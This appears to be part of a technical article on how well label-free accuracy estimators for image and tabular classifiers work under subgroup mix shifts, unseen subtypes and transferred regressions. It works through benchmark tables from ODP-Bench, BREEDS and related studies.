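Ranking by confidence reverses the correct order of models 1 to 3 but gets the order of models 3 to 5 right. In real models, the turning point needn't be at exactly 50% accuracy. It could be higher because, as Li and colleagues describe, networks trained on imbalanced classes tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one. A model that gets more of a rare class right would then replace confident mistakes with correct predictions made with less confidence.

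The benchmark results fit this explanation fairly well when set beside the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues got from ordinary training.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | DoC's correlation | Dispersion score's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 0.825 | 0.475 |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 0.369 | 0.602 |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | −0.752 | 0.782 |

DoC ranks the models well where accuracy is highest and in reverse order where accuracy is below 50%. MaNo and NI also have their lowest correlations on CheXpert, as does MDE with its sign reversed. But this comparison covers only three datasets, and the accuracies come from different models, so this explanation is plausible at best.

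The dispersion score and the nuclear norm should do the opposite on a single-class target, ranking weak models correctly and strong ones in reverse. The dispersion score does best on CheXpert, as expected. But on Waterbirds, both scores have clearly positive correlations, which should be negative if most models are above 50% accuracy.

The ODP-Bench models may be worse on waterbirds on land than Yang and colleagues' models. Four of the six configurations start from weights learned without class labels, and Yang and colleagues found that supervised pretraining gave better worst-group results in most of their experiments. The dispersion score also depends on how far apart a network's features are, and the typical distance may differ between a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Either way, the most consistent estimator in this test may have done well because the models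 were weak. Someone choosing among models that are all 70 to 95% accurate on the new data has no good reason to expect a correlation of 0.6.

Agreement-on-the-line was expected to rank the models mostly by their source accuracy. Its correlations of 0.473 on Waterbirds, 0.162 on CelebA and −0.530 on CheXpert suggest that source accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, and may even be misleading on CheXpert. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they compared rules for when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the best available on CelebA and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert.

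### Are spurious correlations to blame?

Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimators may fail because spurious correlations make classifiers overconfident on certain subgroups, such as blond men in CelebA. This is a reasonable explanation for the confidence-based estimators, but if every model were equally overconfident, the ranking of the models would not change.

Overconfidence worsens the estimated ranking of models only if it varies between them, and it reverses the ranking if the worse models are overconfident enough to get higher accuracy estimates than the better ones. The missing class is enough to explain COT's failure without overconfidence.

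To test their explanation, they went back to PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. They used each category on its own as a target, which makes a single-class subgroup without a strong spurious correlation, and ran the five estimators that don't need a variety of classes.

| Estimator | Seven PACS categories, lowest to highest | Average on the three subgroup datasets |
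|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.22 |
| DoC | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.15 |
| NI | 0.76 to 0.85 | −0.32 |
| MaNo | 0.28 to 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.04 |

None of the 35 PACS correlations is negative, which shows that a single-class target alone isn't enough to make these five estimators fail. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. But PACS differs from the subgroup datasets in several other ways, any of which might matter.

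One difference is the kind of shift. The PACS models are trained on three styles of image and tested on the fourth, for example sketches after photographs, paintings and cartoons. A sketched horse looks different from every horse in the training data, so a model that classifies sketches poorly is likely to be less confident on them. When only the mix of subgroups changes, the images within each subgroup look the same as they did in training.

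The number of classes also matters, because the argument about confident mistakes depends on there being only two. With two classes, any probability a model takes away from the wrong answer must go to the right one. With seven classes, an uncertain model can spread its probability over several wrong answers, so its confidence can be well below 50%. Low confidence then goes with low accuracy, as the estimators assume.

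The subgroup targets were also chosen because earlier models did worst on them, whereas Yu and colleagues used every category in PACS. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary subgroup from Waterbirds or the worst category from PACS.

A more decisive test would change only the correlation between bird and background. Someone could train one set of models on Waterbirds with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background, and another set on the same birds with the backgrounds evenly split. Both sets would then be tested on the same pictures of waterbirds on land. If ATC ranked the models in the second set well and those in the first set badly, the spurious correlation would be the likely cause of the bad ranking. The second set would probably be more accurate on these pictures, so the test would need some models with similar accuracies in both sets.

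### How much can 30 models show?

The targets are small, so the true accuracies measured on them are noisy. On CelebA, which has 180 pictures, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with about 2 points for the other two targets. A ranking depends on the differences between models, which are less noisy if the models get the same pictures wrong. But if two equally good models differ on 20% of the CelebA pictures, with one right and one wrong, the gap between their measured accuracies still has a standard error of 3.3 points.

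For most estimators, this noise should push correlations toward zero, so some of the weak results on CelebA may understate a real relationship. The noise matters much less for COT, because on these targets a confident model's COT score depends directly on its measured accuracy, including the noise. COT would rank the models backwards even if all the differences between them were due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the 30 models come from only six configurations. For 30 unrelated models, a correlation beyond ±0.36 would occur by chance about once in twenty times; for six, the equivalent threshold is about ±0.89. Five models that share an architecture and starting weights are likely to resemble each other, so the right threshold is somewhere in between. COT's correlations on Waterbirds and CelebA pass even the stricter threshold. DoC's 0.825 and the dispersion score's 0.782 don't,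 and they are also the two highest of 30 correlations, so they may partly reflect luck. ATC's correlations are hard to tell apart from zero, except perhaps on CelebA.

With so few configurations, a high correlation may also reflect a single difference between them. Suppose models starting from CLIP weights are more accurate on waterbirds on land and lose less confidence there. DoC would then get a high correlation even if it couldn't rank five CLIP models among themselves. A pool with other starting weights might give a very different result.

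The benchmark's tests on PACS show how much an estimator's correlation can depend on the models used. When Yu and colleagues retrained the models with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, COT's correlation rose from 0.498 to 0.804. With RSC, another training method, MaNo's rose from 0.489 to 0.788. The target images were the same each time. Gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 between two estimators on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

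The averages in the table deserve even less weight, because they include MDE with its original sign and two estimators, COT and COTT, whose main assumption the targets violate by design. Leaving out COT and COTT and reversing MDE's sign raises the average to 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.36 on CelebA. Both averages are still poor but no longer the lowest in the benchmark. With the same changes, the average is about zero on both CivilComments and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, and −0.24 on CheXpert, which remains the lowest.

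### Who is in the CheXpert target?

The contents of the CheXpert target are somewhat uncertain. ODP-Bench uses the same numbers of training and validation images as Yang and colleagues, who test on 33,419 X-rays and predict whether a patient has any pathology. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that 40.7% of CheXpert's images are of women, and that only about 10% of those are labelled "No Finding". A test set of that size should include about 12,200 images of women with a pathology, but the target has only 661.

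The target may be restricted to one race, since Yu and colleagues list both race and sex as spurious attributes. If race and sex are roughly independent, the test set should have about 640 images of ill Black women, close to 661. But it should also have about 720 images of white women with no finding, so the count isn't enough to identify the target group.

COT's result suggests that the worst group in CheXpert is healthy patients, although the published description is "ill while female". If about 90% of the source is ill and the target contains only ill women, COT should rank every model below 90% accuracy in the correct order. Its correlation was −0.786, so most of the models would have to be above 90% on their worst group, which seems unlikely. If the target contained only patients with no finding, who are 10% of the source, COT should reverse the order of all models above 10%, which fits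 the result much better. It would also make sense for the worst group to belong to the rarer class. This is an inference from one estimator's behaviour, but it makes the CheXpert column less secure than the other two.

### Ranking models and estimating accuracy

None of these results show how far an estimate is from the truth. DoC's 0.825 on Waterbirds could come from estimates that are all 5 points too high or all 30 points too high, so a hospital with only one classifier can't use the table to choose an estimator.

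An estimator that ranks models badly can still move in the right direction for a single model. With two subgroups, as the share of the difficult one grows, a classifier's true accuracy and DoC's estimate both change linearly with that share, so the estimate moves either always in the right direction or always in the wrong one. In Flühmann and colleagues' test with artificial bars on chest X-rays, DoC's estimates fell as accuracy fell, though not by enough. That is compatible with DoC's −0.752 on CheXpert, because their test follows a model across many mixes, while the CheXpert figure compares many models on one mix.

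Each target has only one class, so a classifier that labels everyone "blond" is 100% accurate on blond men. A good estimator should rank that classifier first on this target, even though nobody would want to use it in practice. The true ranking of models on these targets therefore depends partly on how readily a model predicts the rare class, as well as on how well it tells the classes apart.

The table also omits an obvious baseline, ranking the models by their accuracy on labelled source data. Overall source accuracy would probably do badly, given the results for CelebA and CheXpert above. Accuracy on the worst class might do much better, and it needs no subgroup labels. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the highest worst-class accuracy, they lost only 5.0 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.4 on CheXpert compared with the best available choice. That result may not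 carry over, because choosing when to stop training one model is a different task from comparing 30 finished models. Without a source-accuracy baseline, though, it is hard to tell whether even a correlation of 0.6 is useful.

### The opposite result on CivilComments

On CivilComments, the collection of online comments, the order of the estimators is nearly reversed. ATC's correlation is 0.806 and agreement-on-the-line's is 0.818, but the nuclear norm's is −0.779 and the dispersion score's is −0.850. COT's is −0.350, which is less bad than on Waterbirds, and COTT's is 0.537.

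The change in this dataset also concerns demographic groups, but the target is much broader, with 133,782 toxic and non-toxic comments. Most models should be right most of the time because the target isn't restricted to the comments they find hardest, and this makes confidence and agreement more useful. The dispersion score and the nuclear norm are less useful because toxic comments are the rarer class, so a model that wrongly flags more harmless comments spreads its predictions more evenly and gets a higher score.

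The dispersion score was the most consistent estimator on the three worst-group targets, but it ranked the CivilComments models almost backwards. ATC did well on CivilComments but gave very little information about the models on Waterbirds. An estimator's performance depends on the size of the change in the mix, the class balance of the target and the accuracy of the models, and the user can't see the last two without labels.

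Newer work hasn't settled which estimators to use on these datasets. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares AC, DoC, ATC, COT and COTT with a new estimator that also uses the predictions of CLIP or a similar general-purpose model. It reports MAE, which ODP-Bench lacks for its subgroup datasets, but doesn't test on Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert. COTT, which ranked models almost backwards on the worst groups of all three datasets, had the second-lowest average MAE over the paper's 18 targets, at 6.72 points against the new estimator's 6.53. Those targets were mainly corrupted images, recollected photographs and unseen subtypes of familiar classes.

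## What happens when the new data contain subgroups absent from the old?

A mix shift changes only how common the existing subgroups are, but new data often contain subgroups that were absent from the old. Su and colleagues give the example of a classifier used to monitor wildlife. Newly catalogued species keep appearing in its data, but they belong to families it was trained to recognize. The classifier only has to put each new species in the right family, not name it.

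BREEDS is the usual test for this kind of change. Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry built it in 2020 from ImageNet, whose classes are narrow and form a hierarchy. BREEDS uses these narrow classes as subgroups, and the classifier predicts the broad class that contains them. The source and target data contain the same broad classes but share no subgroups. The four tasks are Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, where the number in each name is the number of broad classes.

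### Why this is harder than a mix shift

Under a mix shift, someone who knew which subgroup each source image belonged to could measure accuracy on every subgroup and would then need only the new shares. That isn't possible for an unseen subgroup. If unseen subgroups make up a fraction u of the target, and accuracy on the familiar part is A, then

(1 − u)A ≤ target accuracy ≤ (1 − u)A + u

If a classifier is 90% accurate on new data from subgroups it has seen (A), and 20% of the new data come from unseen subgroups (u), its overall accuracy on the new data could be anything from 72% to 92%. On BREEDS, all the new data come from unseen subgroups (u = 1), so the range is 0 to 100%.

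An estimator can match the classifier's accuracy on the source data exactly and still have any amount of bias on a subgroup absent from that data, because matching source accuracy only requires the estimator's biases on the source subgroups to cancel out.

Neither the source data nor the unlabeled target images determine a classifier's accuracy on a new subgroup. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the photographs of an unfamiliar species "waterbird". Its accuracy on them is 80% if the species is a waterbird and 20% if it is a landbird. The source data, the photographs and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so an estimator must produce the same estimate in both, which is off by at least 30 percentage points in one of them.

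The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues is a general version of this. For an arbitrary classifier, the target accuracy can be worked out only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumed kind of shift together determine P(y | x) on the target. The covariate shift assumption doesn't help with unseen subtypes, because it covers only inputs that could have occurred in the source. Estimators that work on these subtypes must therefore rely on another assumption, usually that the network is less confident about images it is likely to get wrong.

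### ATC and average confidence on BREEDS

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested their thresholding method, ATC, on all four tasks. They trained the networks from scratch, because a pretrained network might already have learned from the "unseen" subtypes. For each task they used 99 target sets with familiar subtypes and 99 with unseen ones. In each group, 95 of the sets were corrupted images, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The comparison therefore shows how much unseen subtypes add to the error on images that are mostly already corrupted.

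The table gives the MAE in percentage points for a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, after temperature scaling. ATC uses the entropy score.

| Task | ATC, familiar subtypes | ATC, unseen subtypes | AC, familiar subtypes | AC, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.19 | 6.63 | 10.88 | 21.64 |
| Entity-30 | 7.64 | 10.57 | 14.30 | 26.27 |
| Living-17 | 4.21 | 11.39 | 10.46 | 26.11 |
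| Nonliving-26 | 10.26 | 18.26 | 16.14 | 29.87 |

ATC did better than AC in every comparison, but its error on unseen subtypes was still above 10 points on three of the four tasks. DoC's error was within a point of AC's on all the unseen subtypes. GDE, which compares the predictions of two networks, was at most about 3 points better than AC.

The figure of 6.63 on Entity-13 is also favourable. It rises to 10.28 with the confidence score instead of entropy, and to 9.94 with a ResNet-50 instead of the DenseNet.

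ATC probably does better partly because its estimate is more sensitive to a moderate loss of confidence. If a prediction's confidence drops from 95% to 60% and crosses ATC's threshold, ATC counts one fewer correct prediction, while AC lowers its estimate by only about a third of a prediction.

### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

Su and colleagues examined unseen subtypes on uncorrupted images in August 2026. They didn't test label-free estimators, but they measured accuracy and mean confidence separately, which is enough to calculate the errors of AC and DoC. They used four collections of images:

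- **ImageNet-25** has 25 broad classes, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 unseen ones. The training subtypes are very unevenly spread, with 117 for dogs and one for fungi.
- **BREEDS** supplies Living-17 and Nonliving-26. Each broad class has two subtypes in training and two unseen.
- **iNaturalist** covers 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in training and 3,427 unseen.
- **CIFAR-100** has small images in 20 broad classes, with 60 subtypes in training and 40 unseen.

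They trained five architectures from scratch: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network. On CIFAR-100 they used only AlexNet and ResNet-18.

Accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on unseen subtypes than on familiar ones in ImageNet-25, BREEDS and CIFAR-100, and 7 to 13 points lower in iNaturalist. Mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. The table gives results for ResNet-50, except for CIFAR-100, which used ResNet-18. The last two columns follow from the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

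| Images | Accuracy, familiar → unseen | Confidence, familiar → unseen | AC's error | DoC's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | +33.7 | +27.5 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | +21.6 | +19.2 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | +27.6 | +23.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | +26.5 | +22.4 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | +19.3 | +8.9 |

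Both estimators overestimate accuracy in every row. DoC helps most on iNaturalist, because the network is already overconfident by 10 points on familiar species and DoC subtracts that amount. The test sets contain equal numbers of examples from each broad class, so a change in class balance can't explain the errors.

Newer architectures did not stay better calibrated than older ones. Calibration error rose most for the vision transformer on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and for ConvNeXt-T on Nonliving-26. Each figure comes from a single training run, although a second run gave similar gaps.

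Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On Living-17, a randomly chosen correct prediction was more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one 92.8% of the time for familiar subtypes, but only 74.8% of the time for unseen ones. Temperature scaling can do little about this, because it largely preserves how predictions rank by confidence. Confident mistakes also inflate ATC's accuracy estimate.

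### The same loss of accuracy from corruption

Many kinds of shift make networks overconfident, so Su and colleagues checked whether unseen subtypes are any different. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the test images of familiar subtypes, at five strengths each. For each corruption, they interpolated between the strengths to find the one at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen subtypes. They left out any corruption whose five strengths didn't span that loss.

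| Images | Corruptions included | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average in both cases, so DoC would overestimate it by about 11 points under corruption and 19 points on unseen subtypes.

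On Living-17, unseen subtypes lowered confidence by 8.9 points and accuracy to 57%. If confidence falls in proportion to accuracy under corruption, corruption that lowered confidence by the same amount would lower accuracy by about 15 points, to 74%. Someone with only the network's confidence couldn't tell which kind of change had occurred, so they couldn't tell which accuracy was right.

The contrast may be weaker for pretrained networks. Su and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-25 test with a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, and trained only a new final layer. For each point of accuracy lost to unseen subtypes, this network lost 0.52 points of confidence, compared with 0.37 for the one trained from scratch. Under corruption the figure went the other way, from 0.76 to 0.56, which left the two kinds of shift almost equal. (The main comparison implies about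 0.6 for corruption on ImageNet-25, so the 0.76 was probably calculated differently.)

Pretraining thus made the network respond more to new subtypes and less to corruption. Calibration error still rose by 12.8 points on unseen subtypes, compared with 19.2 without pretraining. This result comes from one architecture on one dataset, but it is an important limit on the findings because many networks in use are pretrained, including those in ODP-Bench's subgroup tests.

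### Recalibration and novelty detection

Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes helps with unseen ones, but not enough. The table gives ResNet-50's expected calibration error in points.

| Images | Unseen, before scaling | Unseen, after scaling | Familiar, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 1.6 |
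| iNaturalist | 19.3 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

The network looks well calibrated if you check only the last column. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's score separately, did slightly better than a single temperature on unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25 but worse on the other three datasets. Su and colleagues suggest that it overfits the familiar subtypes.

A single temperature could repair most of the overconfidence if the right one were known. Fitting it to the labels of the unseen subtypes gave a temperature of about 2 to 3 instead of 1.2 to 1.7, and reduced calibration error on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. But the same temperature raised calibration error on familiar subtypes to about 10 points, so it would have to be applied only to the unseen ones. Fitting it also requires labelled examples of the unseen subtypes, and anyone who had those could measure the accuracy directly.

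Giving more weight to source images that resemble the target doesn't solve the problem, because the source has almost no images that resemble an unseen subtype. Garg and colleagues tried an estimator that reweights source images by the network's confidence. Its MAE on the unseen subtypes of Living-17 was 27.0 points, slightly worse than AC's 26.1.

Su and colleagues tested whether three scores could recognise images of unseen subtypes. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random image of an unseen subtype as more novel than a random image of a familiar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

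| Images | Confidence | Energy | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.453 |
| Living-17 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.456 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.463 |
| iNaturalist | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.473 |

An AUROC of 0.72 is too low to be useful for single images. A confidence threshold that flags 5% of familiar images catches only 12 to 16% of images from unseen subtypes in the first three rows, and 6% on iNaturalist. Suppose 100 images out of 1,000 belong to unseen subtypes and the threshold catches 15 of them. It also flags 45 familiar images, so three out of four alarms are false.

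The distance score does slightly worse than guessing. It uses the network's internal features, and training only on broad classes doesn't teach the network to separate the subtypes within a class, so a new subtype can end up among the old ones. Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check for ATC also uses internal features, so it would probably miss many unseen subtypes too. With the pretrained ResNet-50, the distance score's AUROC on ImageNet-25 rose from 0.453 to 0.747, so such a check might do better with a pretrained network.

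### More subtypes in training

The number of subtypes a network has seen in a broad class gives some warning of how it will do on new ones. These are some of ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-25:

| Broad class | Subtypes in training | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Calibration error, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% | 80.6 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% | 60.0 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% | 49.7% | 27.5 |
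| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3% | 82.0% | 9.8 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 2.2 |

For unseen big cats, AC would estimate an accuracy of about 86%, while the true accuracy is 5%. "Cat" is another of the 25 classes, so the network may be confusing the two.

Across all 25 classes, the rank correlation between the number of training subtypes and overconfidence on unseen ones was −0.82. Once the number of subtypes was taken into account, accuracy on familiar subtypes added no information about overconfidence. But the count is only a rough guide, since vegetables had more training subtypes than amphibians and did much worse.

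Classes with more subtypes might also have more training images, so Su and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained networks on one to four subtypes per class while keeping the number of images per class the same. Training on four subtypes instead of one raised accuracy on unseen subtypes from 26.1% to 45.8% and lowered the calibration error on them from 32.5 to 25.8 points. Even with four subtypes, AC would still have overestimated accuracy on unseen subtypes by about 26 points.

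The differences between datasets fit this pattern. The iNaturalist classes average 137 training species each and lost the least accuracy, while the BREEDS classes have two subtypes each and lost about a third or more of their accuracy. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled test.

### How R-squared can be high when the estimates are far off

Some papers report very good results on BREEDS. Xie and colleagues report an average R-squared of 0.948 for ATC on Living-17 across three networks. Their own score, which is based on gradients, gets 0.966 on Entity-13. R-squared can be this high despite errors of 10 or 25 points because of how it is calculated.

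Xie et al. and Garg et al. both tested a ResNet-50, but they trained their networks differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| Task | AC's R-squared | AC's MAE | ATC's R-squared | ATC's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 0.728 | 23.0 | 0.783 | 9.9 |
| Entity-30 | 0.878 | 25.0 | 0.924 | 11.1 |
| Living-17 | 0.880 | 24.9 | 0.938 | 10.3 |

AC on Living-17 has a higher R-squared than ATC on Entity-13, but its error is two and a half times as large.

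The first reason is that R-squared depends on a line fitted using the true accuracies of the target sets under test, which a real user wouldn't have. Deng and colleagues also use this fit. The line removes any constant error, however large. The gradient score can't be converted to an accuracy without such a line, because it measures how strongly one training step on the target data would change the network's last layer, which isn't a percentage.

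The second reason is the choice of target sets. R-squared compares the scatter around the line with the spread of the true accuracies:

R-squared = 1 − (average squared distance from the line) / (variance of the true accuracies)

Suppose the typical distance from the line is 3.4 points. R-squared is then 0.95 if the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only about 0.3 if their standard deviation is 4 points. Including some very easy and some very hard targets therefore raises R-squared even if the predictions are no closer to the line.

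Xie and colleagues built their BREEDS targets from corrupted ImageNet images, and each point in their plot for Entity-13 is one kind of corruption at one strength. The subtypes are the same at every point, so all the variation in accuracy comes from the corruption, and much of it probably comes from the corruption's strength. When Su and colleagues corrupted familiar subtypes of Living-17, 11 of the 15 corruptions lowered accuracy by less than about 32 points at their weakest and by more than that at their strongest.

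A high R-squared on these targets thus shows that a score tracks the accuracy lost to corruption when all the subtypes are unfamiliar. It doesn't show whether the score responds to unfamiliar subtypes, because every target contains them. Testing that would take clean images of unseen subtypes, grouped into target sets with different subtypes. ImageNet-25 has 3,872 such images, enough to make many sets, and accuracy varies from 5% on unseen big cats to 96% on unseen dogs.

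Garg and colleagues plotted familiar and unseen subtypes together, and on Living-17 DoC followed a different line for each. Each line can fit its own points well, so the R-squared values can be high even though Garg and colleagues call the linear correlation on unseen subtypes "poor". A user without labels cannot find the line for the unseen subtypes. When Garg and colleagues fitted a line to DoC on the familiar subtypes of Living-17 and applied it to the unseen ones, the MAE was still 13.7 points.

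## Can an accuracy predictor be trained on other shifts and carried over?

Some estimators learn the relation between confidence and accuracy from other datasets, instead of assuming it in advance. Nobody has labels for the target, but developers can often get labels for data that have shifted in some other way. A trained estimator uses such data in five steps:

1. Make or collect many labelled datasets that differ from the source in various ways.
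2. Run the classifier on each one and record its true accuracy.
3. Compute a statistic for each dataset without using the labels. It could be the distance between its features and the source's, the drop in mean confidence, or a histogram of the confidences.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the statistic.
5. Compute the same statistic on the unlabelled target and use the regression to estimate accuracy.

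The first step can require little new labelling, because altering a labelled image, such as by blurring a photograph of a dog, usually doesn't change its label.

### Learning from altered images

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made all their training datasets from one labelled collection per task. For photographs, they kept the objects, replaced the backgrounds with a patch from another photograph, and applied three alterations chosen at random from six, such as rotation or a change in brightness. They made 1,600 datasets this way and used 1,000 to fit the regression.

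Their statistic was the Fréchet distance, which compares the classifier's internal features on two datasets. If μ is the average feature vector of a dataset and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, then

distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Across the altered datasets, the rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was about −0.91. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to the distance, and also trained a small neural network that used the average features and a summary of the covariances as well. They then tested both on real datasets, two of digits and three of photographs.

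| Test data | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The neural network's estimates were all within about 4 points of the true accuracy, but the straight line's estimate for Caltech was almost 14 points too low. Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to classify but also make the images very different from the training photographs. The straight line always predicts lower accuracy for images that differ more from the training photographs. The neural network may have done better because some of its training datasets also combined simple backgrounds with high accuracy.

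The method assumes that the alterations in the training datasets approximate the changes in the real data. Deng and Zheng point out that if the target had entirely different classes, the regression would still produce an estimate, and it would be wrong. They did not test the method on resampled subgroups.

Developers may also want an estimator for a classifier whose internal features they can't see. Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, proposed estimating the change in a pretrained model's performance for users who are not machine learning experts. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* followed in 2020. When developers can see only a classifier's outputs, a histogram of its confidences is a natural statistic.

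### Why the training shifts matter

Guillory and colleagues tested whether a linear regression still predicts accuracy when the kind of shift changes. They fitted regressions on artificially altered ImageNet images, then tested them on other artificial alterations and on natural shifts, such as sketches and newly collected photographs. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Estimator | New artificial alterations | Natural shifts |
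|---|---|---|
| Assume no change in accuracy | 33 | 23 |
| AC, no regression | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Line fitted to Fréchet distance | 3.9 | worse than AC |
| Line fitted to DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The two fitted lines did equally well on new alterations, so testing on those alone would not have shown that the Fréchet distance carries over badly to natural shifts. Fitting a regression lowered DoC's MAE on natural shifts, which was 7.2 points without one.

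They also tested the estimators on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs collected to be hard for ImageNet classifiers. The DoC line had an MAE of 38.9 points when it was fitted on artificial alterations and 29.3 when it was fitted on natural shifts. The statistic and the target were the same both times, so the difference comes from the choice of training shifts. Both errors are very large. Of the tests here, ImageNet-A most resembles a worst-group target, because its images were chosen for being difficult.

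A regression gives only one estimate for each value of its statistic. If two shifts produce the same value but different accuracies, the estimate must be off by at least half the difference for at least one of them. In the previous section's Living-17 figures, when confidence falls by 8.9 points, accuracy is about 74% under corruption but 57% under unseen subtypes, so any estimate based only on lost confidence is off by at least 8 points in one of the two cases. A more flexible curve or more training datasets can't lower this minimum error, but a second statistic might.

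The same ambiguity occurs in tables of customer data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity may fall because users are less active, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a database join failed and filled some users' activity with zeros, which has no effect on whether they cancel.

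They simulated the first case by sampling more of the less active users, which is a mix shift if we treat activity levels as subgroups. They compared two estimators that make opposite assumptions. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled source records that resemble the target, so it assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs target records with source records and keeps the source labels, so it assumes that only the recorded values have changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of cancellations it catches.

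| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. In the other two cases, it did worse than assuming no change. Neither method is a trained regression, but a regression would have the same problem. If it were trained only on simulated join failures, it would treat a real fall in activity as another failed join.

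### From corrupted images to unseen subtypes

Garg and colleagues tested this transfer on BREEDS. They fitted a line to DoC on shifted images of familiar subtypes, then applied it to images of unseen subtypes. On Living-17, this cut DoC's MAE from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC had an MAE of 10.22 without regression. ATC uses the confidence score here, not entropy as in the previous section. Garg and colleagues also report results for all four tasks, with slightly different figures for Living-17.

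| Task | ATC, no regression | DoC, no regression | DoC, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 8.0 | 22.2 | 8.6 |
| Entity-30 | 10.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| Living-17 | 10.1 | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 19.4 | 29.9 | 18.1 |

The fitted line reduced DoC's error by 39 to 61%, and on Nonliving-26 it did slightly better than ATC. But this test probably favours the fitted line, because nearly all the target sets and nearly all the sets used for fitting consist of corrupted images. Part of the accuracy loss therefore has a cause that was also present in the fitting data.

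Roschewitz and Glocker warn that training a regression on corrupted validation images can't guarantee good estimates under other changes, such as natural subpopulation shifts. They add that labelled data from real shifts are often unavailable in fields like healthcare. Garg and colleagues similarly object that choosing useful simulated datasets takes a lot of prior knowledge about the coming shift.

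A predictor trained on corrupted images can underestimate how much accuracy a classifier loses on clean images of unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues compared corruption and unseen subtypes, matched for lost accuracy. On ImageNet-25, each lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30.3 points, but corruption lowered its confidence by 18.6 points and unseen subtypes by only 10.8. Under corruption, each point of lost confidence went with 1.63 points of lost accuracy. A predictor that applied this rate to the unseen subtypes would predict a loss of 10.8 × 1.63 = 17.6 points, or 58% of the true loss.

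Because the accuracy losses are matched, they cancel, and the share of the true loss that the predictor reports is simply

confidence lost to unseen subtypes / confidence lost to corruption

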